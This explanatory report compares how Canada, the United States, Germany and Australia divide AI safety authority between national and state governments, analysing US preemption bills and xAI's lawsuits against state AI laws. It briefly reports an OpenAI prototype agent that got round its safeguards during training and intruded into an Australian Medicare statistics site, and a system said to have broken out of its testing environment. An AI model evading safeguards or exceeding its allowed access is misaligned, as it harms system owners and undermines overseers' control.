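# Dividing authority over AI safety between national and state governments in Canada, the United States, Germany and Australia

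## Federal government and the stages of an AI model's life

Canada, the United States, Germany and Australia are federations, meaning that their constitutions divide the power to make law between a national government and smaller governments with their own legislatures. Canada has ten provinces, the United States has fifty states, Germany has sixteen Länder (singular Land) and Australia has six states. All of these are states in the general sense of the word. The national parliament cannot take away their powers by passing an ordinary law, which distinguishes them from city councils and from the regions of a country such as France. It would have to change the constitution, which in all four countries requires the agreement of many of the states or of their voters.

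None of the four constitutions, the oldest from 1787 and the newest from 1949, mentions artificial intelligence. AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI, therefore has to fit under powers written for other subjects, such as trade, companies and crime.

### Kinds of power, and what happens when laws collide

A power is exclusive when only one level of government may use it. For example, a Canadian province cannot print its own dollars. A power is concurrent when both levels may make law on the subject, with a rule for conflicts. Australians once married under state law, because the constitution let the national parliament legislate on marriage without taking the subject away from the states. In 1961 the national parliament passed a Marriage Act that displaced the state rules. Residual powers cover whatever the constitution does not list. The US constitution has no clause on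 driving, so each state issues its own driving licences. Residual powers go to the states in the United States, Germany and Australia, and mostly to the national parliament in Canada.

When a valid national law conflicts with a state law, the national law normally prevails. This is called preemption in the United States, paramountcy in Canada and inconsistency in Australia. How much state law is overridden depends largely on the national act's wording. Suppose a national Lift Safety Act begins, "Every owner shall have each lift inspected once a year," when one state already requires an inspection every six months and another only every two years.

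If the act continues, "A state may require more frequent inspections," then the yearly inspection is a floor. The six-month rule stays in force, and owners in the two-year state must now inspect annually. If it instead says, "No state may require more frequent inspections," the yearly inspection is a ceiling and the six-month rule no longer applies. The act might end with a savings clause, such as "State law on building permits and on compensation for injury remains in force." Someone hurt in a badly maintained lift could then still sue under state law, even if the ceiling had removed the state's inspection rule.

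A national parliament can also preempt state law without replacing it. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025), an essay on how Congress should divide AI regulation with the states, gives the example of the US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The Act barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while Congress cut federal regulation of the same matters. It left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and driving aeroplanes on public roads.

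### From training to use

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is a product or service that runs on one or more models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and few companies can afford to build them. Lawmakers tend to use "development" for the work before release and "deployment" for release and what follows, though statutes draw the line in different places.

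A developer trains a model by running data through it and adjusting the weights, often for months, on thousands of specialised chips. The chips sit in one data centre or several, and the staff may work in another state or country. The developer picks the data, sets the training goals and decides when to stop. A data centre's demand for electricity and water affects its neighbours and concerns both levels of government. *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 media release from the Prime Minister of Australia, sets out a plan for national law to make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply and cut their consumption when the grid needs it. The national government would work with the states and territories on where to build the data centres.

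An AI model can cause harm far from where it is being trained, and before training is over. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files. He said the portal held non-sensitive data, and that investigators did not at that stage believe the agent had reached personal information. According to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), the model was a prototype that got round its safeguards during training. A safety law that applied only from release onward would therefore not have covered the incident. OpenAI informed the government in September, three months after the intrusion. It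 is unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

Before release, developers test what a model can do and how it behaves, and some let outsiders test it too. Testers can work over a network from another country, but they need access to the model, and unless the law says otherwise, the developer decides what they see. National governments have begun to gather the expertise that testing requires. The Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* describes a body that will evaluate emerging AI capabilities and share information about them. Poor testing usually causes harm by missing a danger, which later appears wherever people use the model. But a test that lets a model act on live computer networks can also do damage directly.

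Developers also use new models internally to write software or run research, sometimes before outsiders know the models exist. The models run on machines the company owns or rents, and the company alone controls their use. Someone might steal the weights, or an agent might abuse the access the company gave it, and either could harm people anywhere. Governments probably know less about this stage than about any other, because there are no customers to complain and no product to inspect.

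A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own machines and answer requests over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall the copies. Either way, people in every state can use the model on the same day unless the developer blocks some of them.

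Other companies then build the model into products such as record-keeping software for hospitals, a bank's help line or a tool that ranks job applicants. They write instructions for it, connect their own data and sometimes train it further (fine-tuning). Control is now split between the developer, which has shaped the model's abilities and sets the terms of access, and the product maker, which chooses the purpose. The product maker may well be based in one state and sell in all the others. Patients, borrowers or job applicants bear the harm if the product fails. Much of the law that applies at this stage is older than the technology and covers a particular industry. In Australia, for instance, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains that the Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical device software. A separate government review is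 assessing what AI means for healthcare regulation.

The geography is simpler at the use stage. An employer in Ohio that screens applicants with a faulty tool will mostly turn away people who live within commuting distance. The employer, the applicants and the records are all within reach of Ohio officials. States can regulate users without regulating the developer. *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (Kervin, 2026) describes a Canadian provincial bill of November 2026 that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. The province can enforce such a rule against a person who posts a fake video, wherever the model behind the video came from.

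### Why the stage matters for the level of government

Ohio can protect its residents from the faulty hiring tool by forbidding local employers to use it, even if every other state allows it. It can't protect them this way from a dangerous frontier model developed elsewhere. If someone uses that model to plan a cyberattack on the power grid, the attack can reach Ohio even if Ohio has banned the model. Protection depends on the law where the developer works or on a national law.

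Bullock sets out an American rule of thumb that supports the same conclusion. A state has the strongest case for acting on local problems that concern its residents' health, safety and welfare, a responsibility American lawyers call the police power. Trade between states and national security are where the national government's case is strongest. Bullock therefore thinks frontier development should ideally be largely a national matter.

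The same essay warns against settling the division early, and its history of electricity is persuasive. In the 1880s a generator had to stand within a few miles of its customers, and towns did most of the regulating. Alternating current then let power travel much further. States began to take over regulation in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, leaving retail sales to the states. Nobody in 1890 could have drawn that line, since the wholesale market did not yet exist. Bullock concludes that Congress should preempt fairly narrow classes of state AI law over a period of years, as it works out its own policies. A fair objection, which Bullock partly concedes, is that early state rules can be hard to undo once companies have organised around them, and that a polarised Congress may never pass the series of small laws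 that the gradual method requires.

Some bills already divide authority by the stage of a model's life. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed such a bill, a state's ability to enforce a given rule would depend on whether the rule was about development.

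Like Ohio, the national governments of Australia and Canada have no direct control over a training run in California. They can set conditions for entry to their markets, and the planned Australian standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. They can also lobby, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described his government as "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Moving a task from the state to the national level therefore gives government more power over a developer only if the developer is in the country or wants to sell there.

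### The tasks inside "authority over AI safety"

Authority over safety consists of several tasks, which a federation can assign to different levels of government. In the United States, for example, a federal agency sets safety standards for new cars and can order a recall, state police fine dangerous drivers, and people hurt in crashes mostly sue under state law.

For AI, the bundle has six parts. The regulator that Albanese announced on 10 November 2026 would take on several of them nationally, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

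| Task | What it involves | The Australian announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting rules | Saying what developers, product makers or users must do | National safety and security standards for frontier companies |
| Demanding information | Requiring reports on plans, tests and incidents | Rapid notice of incidents to the government |
| Testing | Examining a model's abilities and behaviour | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
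| Ordering a stop | Halting training, release, sale or use | Not listed |
| Punishing | Fines or criminal penalties for breaking the rules | Significant penalties, with criminal ones under consideration |
| Compensating | Making someone pay the people harmed | Not listed |

Some of these tasks are easier to share than others. A company can send the same incident report to two governments with little extra work. Testing is harder to duplicate, because few people can do it well and some of it may draw on secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks. Two authorities with power to order a stop may disagree. Only the state where a developer trains its models could try to halt the training, while any other state could at most keep the product off its own market. Victims can often seek compensation most conveniently in a nearby court, though they may struggle to prove which company's decision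 caused their loss.

In practice, authorities need information before they can act. During the months that OpenAI left the Medicare intrusion unreported, no Australian authority could question the company about it, let alone punish it. The government afterwards commissioned a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

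### The four countries in late 2026

In the United States, California and some other states have laws on frontier developers that Congress has not displaced. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Canada's national government has a new AI strategy and has introduced bills on privacy and children's social media (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). Critics called the 50-page strategy "very short on details" (Global News, *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*). Germany takes its main rules from the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most AI systems. Australia has a national AI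 Safety Institute and an Office of AI, and it has announced its frontier regulator. The government expects to legislate its first AI standards only in early 2027.

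## Where development ends and deployment begins

A law that gives one level of government authority over one stage of an AI model, such as development, has to define when that stage ends. The two most detailed attempts are a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 and a quite different bill that they introduced on 23 July. Congress has passed neither.

### The June draft: a line between stages

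Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Which state laws it would block depends on three definitions.

The draft defines a model as its trained weights alone, so the definition excludes a chatbot's account settings and the filter that checks its answers. It covers models of any size, from a frontier model to a spam filter that a student trains on a laptop.

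Development is what a developer does with a model before deploying it. The draft lists setting the objectives of training or fine-tuning, carrying it out, and deciding whether the model meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model is the developer of the new version.

To deploy a model is to make it available for use, copying or combination with other software.

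A savings clause would let the states keep their generally applicable laws and the remedies of their common law, the judge-made law under which injured people usually sue. They would also keep laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including offering and using products built on a model. The clause would also preserve the enforcement powers that the draft gives state attorneys general. The whole section would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

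The bar protects developers of any model, but the federal duties that come with it apply only to frontier model developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue. Some state rules would therefore disappear without a federal replacement, as state rules on air fares did in 1978. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data from developers of every size, as a law the draft would preempt, and presents the relief for start-ups as a benefit. The same document describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call pointed out that the draft makes no distinction between the two terms.

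It is not always clear which laws fall under the exception for laws of general applicability. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans the unauthorised copying of an artist's voice. Legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made the copying much more accurate, but the ban covers any technology. Bullock found no case that shows how a court would classify such a law, and expects courts to disagree. An article in Just Security likewise warns that judges may interpret “general applicability” in a way legislators did not expect.

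### The July bill: a list of subjects

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, drops the stage of a model's life as the main test. Its section 9 lists three subjects instead:

- disclosure by developers about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- auditing and verification of that work by outsiders
- reporting of safety and security incidents to government

Within those subjects, no state could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill protects four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for those who deploy or use AI systems, laws that protect minors, and rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Rules for deployers and users are protected only if they put no substantive duties on developers over training, evaluation or release.

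According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill is meant to match preemption to the functions that the federal act takes on, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The bill does not define "new", and California's law was already in force, so the state could argue that its duties are not new. That reading would defeat the sponsors' stated purpose, so a court would more likely read "new" as meaning additional to the federal duties.

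Section 9 has no sunset, so the July bar would last until Congress repealed it, whereas the June one would have lapsed after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns against federal preemption of state AI safeguards, objects to this permanence in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. ARI also objects that preemption would begin at once while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. The bill's text largely supports this second objection. Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. The largest companies would not have to hire a licensed assessor until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with room for clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence.

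ARI's third complaint is that loose drafting could extend the bar to ordinary safety rules for patients and consumers. This seems unlikely for disclosure and auditing, because every item under those two headings refers to catastrophic risk. But one item under incident reporting covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", includes the "material failure of a safety mitigation" among its examples, and does not require a catastrophe or a frontier model. If a state ordered the makers of diagnostic software to report such failures, its rule might be preempted, although the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", would help the state's case.

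The list also does not cover a state rule that developers must encrypt their weights, because such a rule does not require a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. Section 9 would apparently leave the rule in place, though the state could not require an outsider to check compliance, and a court might still find that the rule conflicts with another part of the act. The June draft would have displaced the same rule for any model not yet released.

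### The dispute over the June text

Nobody can be sure how many state laws the June draft would displace, because no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating". A court could apply a facial test and check whether the state law's wording regulates model development, or it could apply a functional test and check what the law makes people do in practice.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to apply the functional test. The essay contrasts "specifically regulating" with the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, which displaces a state law that "expressly regulates" the subject. That phrase points a court to the words of the state law. Bullock thinks "specifically" would let a court look further, though not as far as the very broad "relating to" in other statutes. The essay praises the draft's federal safety rules as the best yet proposed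 but judges the draft harmful on balance because of its preemption.

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *National Meat Assn. v. Harris*, which concerned a California law on pigs that cannot walk. A federal statute prevented states from adding their own rules on slaughterhouses' "premises, facilities and operations". California's law included a ban on selling meat from such pigs, and its defenders argued that the federal statute did not normally deal with sales. The Court struck down the ban because it effectively made slaughterhouses remove the pigs from production. The justices reasoned that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on selling meat produced in some other way.

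A state could use the same device for AI by forbidding companies to offer any chatbot whose model was trained on patients' medical records. On its face, the law would regulate an offer to the public, but a company could comply only by training a different model. The ban would be invalid under Bullock's reading.

The analogy is imperfect because the older preemption clauses are broader, as Bullock concedes, and because the June savings clause expressly lets states regulate the "offering" of AI products. A judge could read that clause literally and let states control training through sales bans, or read it narrowly so that the main bar keeps some force. The pig case favours the narrow reading, at least where only retraining would satisfy the state.

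Bullock thinks four sets of state rules will almost certainly be invalidated: a Texas AI statute known as TRAIGA, California's AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189 on automated decisions, and some California privacy regulations. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and other laws on chatbots and children might be invalidated too.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the June preemption "extremely narrow". The draft covers only the development of AI models, but Bullock repeatedly omits the word "model" and writes of laws that regulate AI development. State laws often call a company a developer because it builds a software product, and most such companies build on a model that someone else has released. Under the June draft, their work comes after deployment, so the states keep authority over it. (The European Union's AI Act also treats models and systems separately.) The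 reply adds that a functional test would change little, since few state laws have the effect of regulating how anyone trains a model.

The reply is most convincing on Idaho. Idaho's law places its duties on whoever offers a chatbot to the public, and that operator can meet them with age checks, written instructions to the model, filters on its answers and referrals to crisis services. The law also states that it creates no liability for a model's developer when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

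The reply is weaker for Texas. TRAIGA prohibits, among other things, developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. The reply relies on the fact that the state's attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, but this limits only when the state can act. A penalty imposed after release can still punish a choice made in training, and if the offender fine-tuned a model for the purpose, the prohibition regulates model development on any reading. The state's general criminal law on such material would survive.

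Colorado's law covers makers of automated decision tools and of some components. Bullock predicts that it would be displaced, but according to the reply, most of these companies do not develop models. A court could displace the law for model developers and leave it in force for everyone else.

The reply is wrong about how many companies that would exempt. It describes AI models as expensive engines and focuses on the few firms that can afford frontier training. The June definition has no cost or size threshold, and it counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. A firm that trains a small model to score job applications is a model developer, and so is a bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own letters. The missing word does protect most rules about products, but there are many more model developers than the reply suggests.

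One piece of evidence from the sponsors supports Bullock. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan expected the June draft to displace part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to put a watermark identifying content as AI-made in the images, audio and video their products generate. In a paper on a broader preemption proposal, the Senate Commerce Committee described this as a duty on companies that provide generative AI systems. The content appears only when someone uses the product. A court could disagree with Trahan's office, but if the bar displaces even part of such a rule, it reaches further than the reply allows.

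ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* criticizes the division between development and deployment. It argues that all core safety work happens during development, because companies that only deploy a model have no access to its training data or weights. If so, a state that keeps authority only over deployment has little power over AI safety.

The argument is strongest when it concerns evidence. An applicant who suspects a hiring tool of racial bias needs to know how the vendor trained and tested it. The June draft preserves general civil rights law, so the applicant could still sue and ask the court to order the vendor to hand over its records. But a state probably could not require vendors to keep such records while they train a model, so the vendor might have none to produce.

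ARI overstates its case when it treats training as the only place to make AI safer. Filters and crisis referrals work outside the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can cut off a customer who misuses the model. ARI considers having states regulate employers instead of developers and calls a ban on AI in employment a blunt tool, but a state could adopt a milder rule, such as making employers check an AI system's results on their own applicants and stop using it if it discriminates.

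The dispute is also factual. ARI maintains that only retraining can stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but the reply lists ways to do it without retraining. Neither offers measurements. Under a functional test, whether retraining is necessary would affect the law's validity, and the answer could change as filters and models improve.

### Three state rules under the two texts

Suppose a state adopts three rules. The developer of a generative AI product must publish a summary of its training data before release. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure it responds safely to users who express suicidal thoughts. A vendor of hiring software must tell employers in writing about the risks it knows of.

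| State rule | June text on its face | June text by effect | July text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a training-data summary | Falls | Falls | Stands, unless the summary concerns catastrophic risk |
| Handle suicidal users safely | Stands | Stands if measures outside the model are enough | Stands |
| Document known risks of a hiring tool | Stands | Probably stands | Stands |

The training-data rule resembles AB 2013, and according to both Bullock and the reply, the June draft would displace at least the part about training models. A state could argue that the savings clause protects the rule because publication happens "upon" deployment. That argument is unlikely to succeed, since the developer would have to track its data throughout training. The July bill would displace the rule only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A state could therefore still require a summary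 that helps authors find out whether a developer used their books, but not a list of the virology papers in the data meant to help officials judge the danger of biological weapons.

The chatbot rule applies to a product in use, so on its face it is outside the June bar. Whether its effect also keeps it outside depends on how much the state demands. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state laws, concludes that a rule on how companies offer chatbots is easier to preserve than one that requires changes to training, testing or design. If the state set a pass mark that no filter could reach, the rule would start to resemble the ban on selling pig meat. The July bill does not block the rule. If the state also required a report each time the safeguards failed, however, the bill's loosely drafted item on incidents could be a problem when the chatbot's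 operator had trained its own model. Even then, the state's requirements would be safe where they concern minors, because the bill separately protects laws on harm to children.

Under the hiring rule, the vendor must write down what it already knows and pass it on with the product. Doing so is part of offering the tool for sale and requires no change to any model. Bullock might disagree, having listed Colorado's law among those almost certain to be preempted. The case for preemption would be much stronger if the state required vendors to look for unknown risks before release, because the June draft counts evaluation before deployment as development. Under the July text, even that requirement would survive preemption if the risks were the ordinary ones of hiring.

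### Cases that strain the line

A model that its developer uses internally before release is hard to classify as either in development or deployed. When the July bill was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 121 of the June draft defines deploying a model as making it available for use, but does not specify to whom. A separate definition for the draft's federal duties covers only models made available to a third party, and excludes access for development or assessment.

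If a company's own engineers count as users under section 121, the company deploys a model on the day they first write code with it. States could then regulate what followed, perhaps including the remaining safety tests. If engineers do not count, a company could use a model internally for a year and no state could regulate it. The July bill explicitly addresses internal use. It would require large frontier developers to send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use. States would have little power to require the same information, because the bar on disclosure rules covers a model's capabilities and test results as well as the developer's policies.

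Fine-tuning by customers can fall on both sides of the line between development and deployment. If a hospital downloads a released model and trains it further on its own notes, its work comes after the original model's deployment. But the hospital is also the developer of the fine-tuned version, which it has not yet deployed. A state rule on how hospitals fine-tune models could therefore fall under both the bar and the savings clause, and section 121 does not settle which prevails. The July bill reduces this problem but does not solve it. The hospital may well count as a developer there too, because it trains a model, but the bar would protect it only from duties in the three listed subjects. The July bill's emergency orders also cover later versions of a dangerous model, including fine-tuned and merged ones, but section 9 has no such rule.

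Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under either text because it makes them available for copying. The decision to publish is harder to classify, because the June draft counts deciding whether a model meets the safety threshold for release as part of development, while leaving laws on deployment to the states. A state law that forbids publishing the weights of any model that fails a certain safety test regulates both the decision and the act. California could defend such a law as a rule about release, and a developer could challenge it as a rule about testing. Under the July bill, a state could not require developers to obtain a certificate before publishing weights. It might still be able to ban publication of some models outright, because bans are not on the bill's list of subjects closed to state law. That would be an odd result, since a ban is stricter than a certificate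 requirement, and a court might well find that the ban conflicted with the act as a whole.

Most commercial models also change after release. The June draft defines a model as a set of weights, so a strict reader could treat each retrained version as a new model with its own period of development. States could then never regulate the training of an update before its release. On a looser reading, the model stays the same through its updates, and states could regulate the training of the second version but not the first. Both bills use the term "substantial modification" for a change in how a frontier model is deployed that is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The term could have helped here, but the bills apply it to federal duties such as safety reports, and neither preemption section mentions it. Rewriting only a chatbot's standing instructions does not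 alter the weights, so under the June draft a state could regulate that update even if it changed the chatbot's behaviour more than retraining would have.

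## The United States: states may act until Congress displaces them

Each American state has a general police power over health, safety and welfare, which its legislature can use to regulate AI unless the US Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. The legislature does not need a clause in the Constitution that permits the regulation, whereas Congress must base every act on a power that the Constitution lists.

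For AI, the most useful item on that list is the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". Courts have read it broadly since the late 1930s. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a federal limit on wheat that a farmer grew largely for use on his own farm, because such wheat, added up across many farms, affected the national price. Training a commercial model falls much more clearly within this power, because the developer buys chips made abroad, hires staff in several states and plans to sell access in all fifty. Congress can therefore regulate development as well as deployment, and it could probably regulate a model that a company uses only internally.

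Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. A federal statute without a preemption clause still displaces a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Occasionally courts find a federal scheme so thorough that it occupies a whole field, but that field is usually much narrower than the technology involved. Bullock's example is the Atomic Energy Act, which courts read as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants and state laws motivated by fear of radiation. Many other state laws on nuclear plants survived. In 1983 the Supreme Court even let California refuse new plants until there was an approved way to dispose of the waste, because it accepted that the state's concern was cost.

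No federal statute of this kind covers AI safety, so California can regulate how a developer tests a model before release, and Ohio can regulate how an employer uses a hiring tool. The Constitution does not distinguish between developing a model and deploying it. That distinction would affect a state's power only if Congress put it into a statute, as the June 2026 draft would.

### State laws and training done elsewhere

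Congress's power over commerce also limits the states when Congress has not acted. This implied limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is mainly meant to prevent protectionism. A state that imposed heavy obligations on out-of-state developers but exempted its own would probably lose in court, according to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025).

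State laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike face a milder test, set in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Such a law is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona required a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state, to protect the reputation of the state's growers. The company packed them just across the border in California and would have had to build a new plant to comply. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona, but added that the case did not involve safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation.

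The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to make most of the changes. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the industry's lawsuit, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how people work in other states.

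The California law in the 2012 slaughterhouse case also used a sales ban to change production. California lost that case because a federal statute barred state rules on slaughterhouse operations, whereas no federal statute covered the size of the pens.

Suppose Ohio forbids anyone to offer a frontier model to Ohioans unless the developer has tested whether it helps users make biological weapons. The testing takes place in California. The law is probably valid under *Ross*, because it sets a condition for entering Ohio's own market and applies equally to Ohio companies. Testing the model once would cost the developer less than building a separate version for Ohio, so people in every state would get the tested model. A state with no frontier developers can therefore influence development, provided the developer wants its customers.

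If Ohio instead required every company that trains a large model to register with the state, including companies located elsewhere that do no business in Ohio, the law would very likely fail. *Ross* did not overturn the older cases against laws that directly regulate dealings elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. *Ross* also does not settle whether Ohio could regulate a model that a company uses only on its own machines in California, if the company sells a less capable model in Ohio. The company has a connection to Ohio but the California model does not, even though an accident with it could harm Ohioans.

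xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) tests these limits. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, and the complaint attacked Colorado's SB 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI systems. The law defined a consumer as any Colorado resident, without requiring that the resident be in Colorado at the time. According to the complaint, xAI could be liable if a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok for a medical decision. The complaint cites a 2022 appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law that covered bullion sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world.

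That is a good argument against the definition, but xAI might gain little by winning it. A court could limit the law to decisions made in Colorado, or the legislature could add a few words to the law. The argument would not help xAI against a state that regulates only what companies offer inside its borders.

xAI also invoked *Pike*. It would have to alter Grok for the whole country and perhaps retrain it, the complaint maintained, while the benefit to Colorado was speculative, since the legislature had cited no evidence of AI discrimination and other statutes already prohibited it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar case in September 2025 against proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, on the ground that they were unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock considers this argument meritless, because it asks judges to replace a legislature's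 policy judgment with their own.

Bullock is probably right about the outcome, but *Ross* supports the point less firmly than the commentary suggests. Only three justices joined the passage the commentary quotes about leaving such choices to voters. Six justices kept some version of the *Pike* test, and four would have let the pork producers try to prove their case. A state law that forced developers to retrain their models at great expense, with no benefit the state could explain, might still fail. The existing frontier laws mostly require companies to write, publish and report things, which is far less burdensome.

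### Free speech and xAI's three lawsuits

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, has so far been a bigger obstacle for the states than the Commerce Clause. It restricts Congress just as much, so if a court held that a state disclosure rule violated it, the same rule would also be invalid as a federal law.

xAI brought its first case against California's training-data law, AB 2013. Each developer's summary must address twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The law covers models released since 2022, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains, and xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government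 to take private property without compensation, and xAI regards the details of its datasets as trade secrets.

The outcome of the speech claim depends largely on which test the courts apply. A state that compels speech normally has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that test. Courts are more lenient when a state makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, a standard that comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertisements. In its Colorado complaint, xAI argued that *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertising, and that a report on bias is not purely factual because the developer must adopt the state's definition of discrimination to write it. The second argument has some force for bias reports but is much weaker for AB 2013, since which datasets a company used is a matter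 of fact.

Courts have disagreed about similar laws for social media. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with Musk's company X against a state law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and other categories of content. In August 2026 a judge in Manhattan applied the lenient test and dismissed X's challenge to a New York law on the same subject (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*). The New York ruling does not bind the Ninth Circuit, where the AB 2013 case is now.

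On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that this is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, and groups including the Knight Institute filed supporting briefs in July. CAIDP, a policy group that backs the law, expected an opinion later in the year, according to its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

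Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal would endanger disclosure laws beyond the one on training data, since a duty to publish a safety framework also compels a developer to speak. The fear is reasonable, but the court could rule more narrowly, because the appeal concerns only whether California may enforce its training data law while the case continues.

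The Colorado suit of 9 April 2026 went further, claiming that SB 24-205 would force xAI to change what Grok says, not just publish a document about it. It also alleged that the law was too vague and violated equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. If courts accepted that training choices are protected speech, many kinds of rules on AI development would be much harder to defend, whether Congress or the states made them.

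The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between races or sexes while permitting some discrimination in favour of diversity. It did not argue that Colorado interfered with commerce between states, although the White House's main complaint about state AI laws is that they burden a national industry.

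Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement. The order protected xAI from penalties for anything that happened up to 14 days after a ruling on its request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) counts this as the federal government's first win against a state AI law, which is generous because no judge decided whether the law was constitutional. Colorado's attorney general had also joined the request for the pause, which was made because the legislature would probably replace the law, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes. The legislature has since replaced it, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that some or all of the claims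 may now be moot. The order gave xAI 28 days from the adoption of a replacement to file a new motion or an amended complaint, according to HR Dive.

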